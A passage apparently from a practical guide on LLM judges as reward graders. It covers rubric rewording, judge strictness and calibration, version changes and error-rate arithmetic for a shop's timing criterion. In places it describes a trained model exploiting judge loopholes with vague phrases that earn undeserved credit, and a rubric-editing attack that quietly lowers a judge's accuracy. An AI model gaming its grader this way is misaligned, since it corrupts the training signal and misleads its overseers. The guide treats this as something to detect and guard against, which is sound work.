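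A changed verdict can be an improvement. In the paper's example, an agent correctly refuses an illegal request. The judge labels the refusal unsafe under the original policy but safe when the exceptions come first, so the second verdict seems right. A paraphrase test therefore also needs expert labels to show whether a changed verdict is better or worse.

The shop could run its rubric several times unchanged, then try a few rewordings that keep its meaning on the same replies. If rewording changes the verdicts on one criterion much more often than rerunning does, the replies whose verdicts changed may show what is ambiguous in that criterion. Results from someone else's rubric are a poor guide. When Weng and colleagues switched to a different safety policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the least affected by rewording of the four smaller judges to the most affected.

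General benchmarks can't replace this test. Chen and colleagues describe an attack in which natural-looking edits to a rubric lowered a judge's accuracy on a chosen type of task by up to 27.9%, while its benchmark results held steady.

### Strictness, new judge versions and repeated scoring

A judge can give consistent scores that are far from those people would give. In Sunkavalli (2026), *LLM Judges as Raters*, twelve models scored 977 Brazilian practice essays from 0 to 1,000, three times each. Their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the strictest model's average score was 219 points below the most lenient model's.

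A small sample of human-scored essays can correct much of this difference. Sunkavalli measured each judge's average difference from the human scores and shifted the judge's scores by that amount. The table shows the typical error that remained on other essays.

| Human-scored essays used | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| 10 | 167 |
| 30 | 162 |
| 100 | 160 |

Most of the improvement came from the first ten essays. Stretching or squeezing the scale as well reduced the error to 154. Neither correction can fix a judge's disagreements with people about individual essays. With a pass mark of 600, one strict judge wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After calibration on 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%.

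If the reward is a single score from the judge, GRPO's rescaling cancels such a correction. The correction matters when the shop sets a pass mark or compares this month's scores with last month's, and it may need redoing after the rubric is rewritten. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the rubric, the judges' order from lenient to strict stayed much the same in Portuguese (rank correlation 0.89) but changed considerably for a set of English essays (0.56).

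Switching to a new version of a judge can change scores just as much. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. If both versions scored the same 20 essays, a user would have at least an 86% chance of detecting each of four of the five version changes in the study. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, would take about 100 essays.

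Customers can't always keep the judge they tested. OpenAI has set shutdown dates between 23 October and 11 December 2026 for five of the nine judge models listed in its grader documentation. One of Sunkavalli's judges became unavailable partway through the study. A customer who has to switch should rerun the whole test set, because the new judge may apply individual criteria differently even if its average score is the same.

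Repeated scoring doesn't solve these problems. Nine of the twelve judges were already consistent enough with one score per essay by Sunkavalli's standard, and the other three needed two. But a judge that is 133 points too strict on average will still be that strict after ten tries. Two trained people had scored four sets of English essays. The best judge's scores were closer to the human scores than the two people's scores were to each other on only one of those sets.

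### Whether a stricter rewrite is worth it

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the shop tightens its timing criterion. On replies that experts have labelled, the false positive rate falls from 15% to 6%, but the false negative rate rises from 5% to 12%. If 30% of replies truly meet the criterion, 1,000 replies would give these results:

| Verdicts on 1,000 replies | Old wording | New wording |
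|---|---|---|
| Deserved credits | 285 | 264 |
| Undeserved credits | 105 | 42 |
| Good replies refused credit | 15 | 36 |
| Undeserved share of all credits | 27% | 14% |

The undeserved share is the number of undeserved credits divided by the number of all credits. It is 105 / 390 (27%) with the old wording and 42 / 306 (14%) with the new. The rewrite roughly halves this share and reduces total mistakes from 120 to 78.

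If the mistakes are random, however, the rewrite hardly improves the training signal. Before the rewrite, replies that meet the criterion averaged 0.95 on it and replies that fail it averaged 0.15, a gap of 0.80. After the rewrite, the averages are 0.88 and 0.06, a gap of 0.82.

The rewrite is much more useful if the old mistakes followed a pattern. Suppose most of the 105 undeserved credits went to replies that promised the money "as soon as possible". The model could easily learn that phrase, so refusing it credit removes an incentive to use it. The 21 additional good replies that the new wording rejects also need to be checked for a pattern. If they all name a weekday instead of a date, the model will learn to avoid weekdays, which does customers little harm. If they are all in Spanish, the rewrite could make the model worse for Spanish-speaking customers. In either case, adding a line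 to the rubric that accepts the rejected form may recover those replies without restoring the old loophole.

The effect of a judge's mistake also depends on the criterion's role. Timing is worth 0.3 in the shop's rubric, so a reply loses less than a third of its score when the judge wrongly refuses credit for it. If timing were a gate, the same mistake would make the reply score zero. In a group of eight good replies, the chance that at least one wrongly gets zero would rise from 34% to 64%.

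A small test can miss the harm a rewrite does to good replies. Of 200 labelled replies, only 60 would meet the criterion. The judge would wrongly reject about three of them under the old wording and about seven under the new. That difference could be chance, because even if the new wording were no stricter on good replies, four changed verdicts would all go the same way one time in eight. The fall in undeserved credits, from 21 to about 8, would be much clearer. The shop should therefore add more good replies to the test before deciding that the rewrite does them little harm.

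### Measuring again during training

As the model improves, the stricter wording can lead the judge to make more mistakes than the old one. Suppose 80% of replies now meet the timing criterion and the judge's error rates stay the same. The judge would make 70 mistakes per 1,000 replies with the old wording and 108 with the new, because there are more good replies to wrongly reject and fewer bad ones to wrongly credit. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the stricter wording is better only while less than about 56% of replies meet the criterion.

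The error rates won't stay the same either, since training reinforces any reply the judge wrongly accepts. Suppose the model finds a new vague phrase that the judge accepts, and the false positive rate under the new wording rises from 6% to 40%. If 30% of replies still meet the criterion, just over half of all credits are now undeserved, a larger share than before the rewrite. The grader that Egashira and colleagues set to accept near misses got worse by even more.

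The shop therefore needs fresh expert labels at several points in training. A random sample of credited replies is enough to estimate what share didn't deserve credit, but finding good replies that the judge rejected also requires a sample of rejected replies. The shop can add any new tricks it finds to the test set for the next rewrite.
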